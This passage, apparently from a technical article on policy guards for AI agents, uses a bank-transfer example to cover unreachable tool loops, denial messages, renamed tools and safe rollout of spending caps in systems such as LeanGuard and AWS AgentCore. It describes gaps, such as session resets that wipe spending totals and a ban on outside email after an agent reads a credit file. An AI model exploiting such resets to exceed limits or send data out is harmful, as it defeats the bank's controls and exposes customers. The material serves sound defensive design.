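A simple procedure finds such loops. It lists every tool with the steps it requires and marks the tools that have a `permit` and require nothing. It then keeps marking any tool whose required steps are all marked, until nothing changes. Tools left unmarked can never run.

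| Tool | Required steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `get_account_balance` | none | marked in round 1 |
| `approve_transfer` | `run_fraud_check` | never marked |
| `run_fraud_check` | `approve_transfer` | never marked |
| `transfer_funds`, above $1,000 | `get_account_balance`, `approve_transfer` | never marked |

Large transfers depend on the loop but aren't part of it. If the balance lookup had no `permit`, it would never get a mark either, and even small transfers that require a lookup would be impossible.

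A denied first step can cause many later steps to fail. Of the 1,918 legitimate DTap cases that agents solved without a guard but failed under LeanGuard, 992 were medical cases in which LeanGuard had denied the patient's registration. Most later calls in the medical tests then failed because the patient didn't exist.

Time windows can create dead ends without a loop. In AWS's example of mutually exclusive tools, a transaction-history lookup blocks transfers for two minutes. If the bank also required such a lookup within the minute before each transfer, a lookup at 10:00 would be too old by 10:01, but the block would last until 10:02. Transfers are possible only if a lookup stays valid for longer than it blocks them.

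The marking procedure would miss this because it ignores time. For each tool, the bank should therefore keep at least one complete sequence, with realistic delays, that must end in success, and run it after every rule change. A tool whose calls are always denied in production is also worth checking.

### Denial messages

What an agent does after a denial depends partly on the information in the denial message. In the LeanGuard experiments, agents that received a bare denial made the same call on their next attempt, and were denied again, in 30% of cases. When the denial included feedback, this fell to 22%, and the share of denied actions that agents later completed properly rose from 5.5% to 9.1%.

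Many of them shouldn't have. Sankar and colleagues sorted 1,613 denials by what would have fixed them:

| What would fix the call | Denials |
|---|---|
| A tool from the agent's own interface | 534 |
| An earlier step, such as authentication | 298 |
| Different argument values | 252 |
| Nothing, because the action was already done | 191 |
| The customer's approval | 185 |
| Nothing, because the policy forbids the action | 153 |

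A denial message should not encourage another attempt in the 344 cases that nothing could fix. In the other cases, it has to identify the right remedy. In the running example, "Limit exceeded" at 10:40 gives the agent no reason to wait, so it may keep trying. A better message would state that $1,000 is available now and $3,000 will be available from 11:00 if no other transfer happens in between.

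Even after an accurate message, the agent might immediately send $1,000 when the customer wanted to pay a $2,000 bill in full. The message should therefore include an instruction to ask the customer before changing the amount.

LeanGuard has an experimental tool that looks for a corrected version of a denied call and proves that the policy allows it. In one example, an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and the agent proposes to spend 70 more. The tool can suggest 40, if the task allows a smaller amount. In a test on recorded denials, it found a correction for 88 of the 252 caused by argument values, in a median of two milliseconds. Nearly all of these corrections changed the payment method or the bill, and none involved a spending total. The agents never received the suggestions, so the effect on live tasks is unknown.

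The proofs don't cover LeanGuard's hints, which are ordinary text. In the bank's dead end, a truthful hint for each rule would send the agent back and forth between the fraud check and the approval. After a few denials of the same task, the agent's program should stop and pass the case to a person. It should also do so when the history is unavailable, because no change to the request will help.

### Changes to tools, fields and counters

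A correct rule can stop working when something around it changes. Suppose a supplier renames `transfer_funds` to `send_money`. If the bank permits each tool by name, the gateway denies the new one until somebody adds a policy, which is inconvenient but safe. If the bank has a `permit` for all tools, `send_money` works immediately and has no limit.

Replacing the old name everywhere in a Rego rule is also wrong at first. At 10:40, the sum would omit the two earlier transfers, which the log lists under `transfer_funds`, and the third would pass. The rule has to accept both names until the last old event has left the window:

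```rego
e.tool in {"transfer_funds", "send_money"}
```

Renamed fields need the same treatment, and a test can use a history that contains both forms.

A new rule may also need data that nobody recorded. If the enforcement point has never stored recipients, the policy can't correctly apply a cap on the number of different recipient accounts per day until 24 hours after storage begins. If the log keeps only one day of history, a weekly cap needs a week of preparation. The `history_from` check in the Rego policy would deny every transfer during that time, so the bank should start recording well before enforcing the rule.

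A stored counter's meaning can change while its name stays the same. If the platform team decides that `transfers_last_hour` should include bill payments, the policy still compares it with $5,000, but customers reach the limit sooner. Giving the new quantity a new name makes the change visible in the policy file, and running both counters for a while shows how much they differ. The bank also has to save the rule version with each decision, or an auditor won't be able to reproduce that decision.

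AgentCore ends active sessions when a temporal policy changes, so the application has to be ready to start new ones. According to AWS, the next request with an old session identifier fails with an HTTP 409 error.

Because the new session starts with an empty history, the agent has to repeat any earlier lookup or approval that a rule requires. Cumulative totals also restart at zero, which loosens the limits on them. If the bank updates three temporal policies one after another within an hour, a customer's agent could spend up to $5,000 before the first update and up to $5,000 more after each one, or $20,000 in all. It's better to make the changes together, at a quiet time.

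The ban on outside email after reading a credit file also disappears, although the file's contents may still be in the model's context. If an application handles the 409 error by quietly retrying in a new session, the agent could send the email. The application should also start a new conversation that contains none of the old text.

### A safe order for changing a live cap

Suppose the bank wants to lower its limit from $5,000 to $3,000 while agents are working. The following order keeps at least one cap in force throughout, provided that the history survives the change:

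1. Write down the new limit with examples, including a customer who has already passed it. Someone who has sent $2,000 at 10:00 and $2,000 at 10:20 can send nothing at 10:40 and $1,000 at 11:00.
2. Start recording any new fields, and wait until the record covers the whole window.
3. Run the sequence tests, then replay several weeks of logs with the old rule and the new one.
4. Add the new rule in log-only mode and leave the old one active. Check a sample of the denials by hand, and include busy days such as payday.
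5. Make the new rule active without removing the old one. Each rule can block a transfer, so the stricter one decides.
6. Run the test sequence through the live gateway with a test customer, and confirm that the expected transfer fails.
7. Remove the old rule once the new one has worked for at least a full window. Keep its text and dates for audits.

If the new rule blocks too much after step 5, the bank can turn it off and the old cap still applies. When the bank raises a cap, the new rule has no visible effect until step 7, so the test with a live customer account has to come after that.

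AgentCore doesn't keep the history through these changes. Adding the log-only policy in step 4 ends the open sessions, since AWS makes no exception for log-only policies, and activating it in step 5 probably ends any sessions opened since then. AWS's documentation doesn't list removing a policy as something that ends sessions, but the private-bank walkthrough does, so the bank should expect a third reset in step 7.

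A plain Cedar `forbid` on transfers can cover these gaps. If it's active before each reset and stays active for 60 minutes afterwards, every earlier transfer has left the window by the time transfers resume, so an empty history gives the right total. But three resets would then stop agent transfers for three hours. If the payment system enforces its own hourly cap, the bank can skip the pauses, because the payment system's total doesn't depend on AgentCore's sessions. The bank would have to lower that cap to $3,000 as well.
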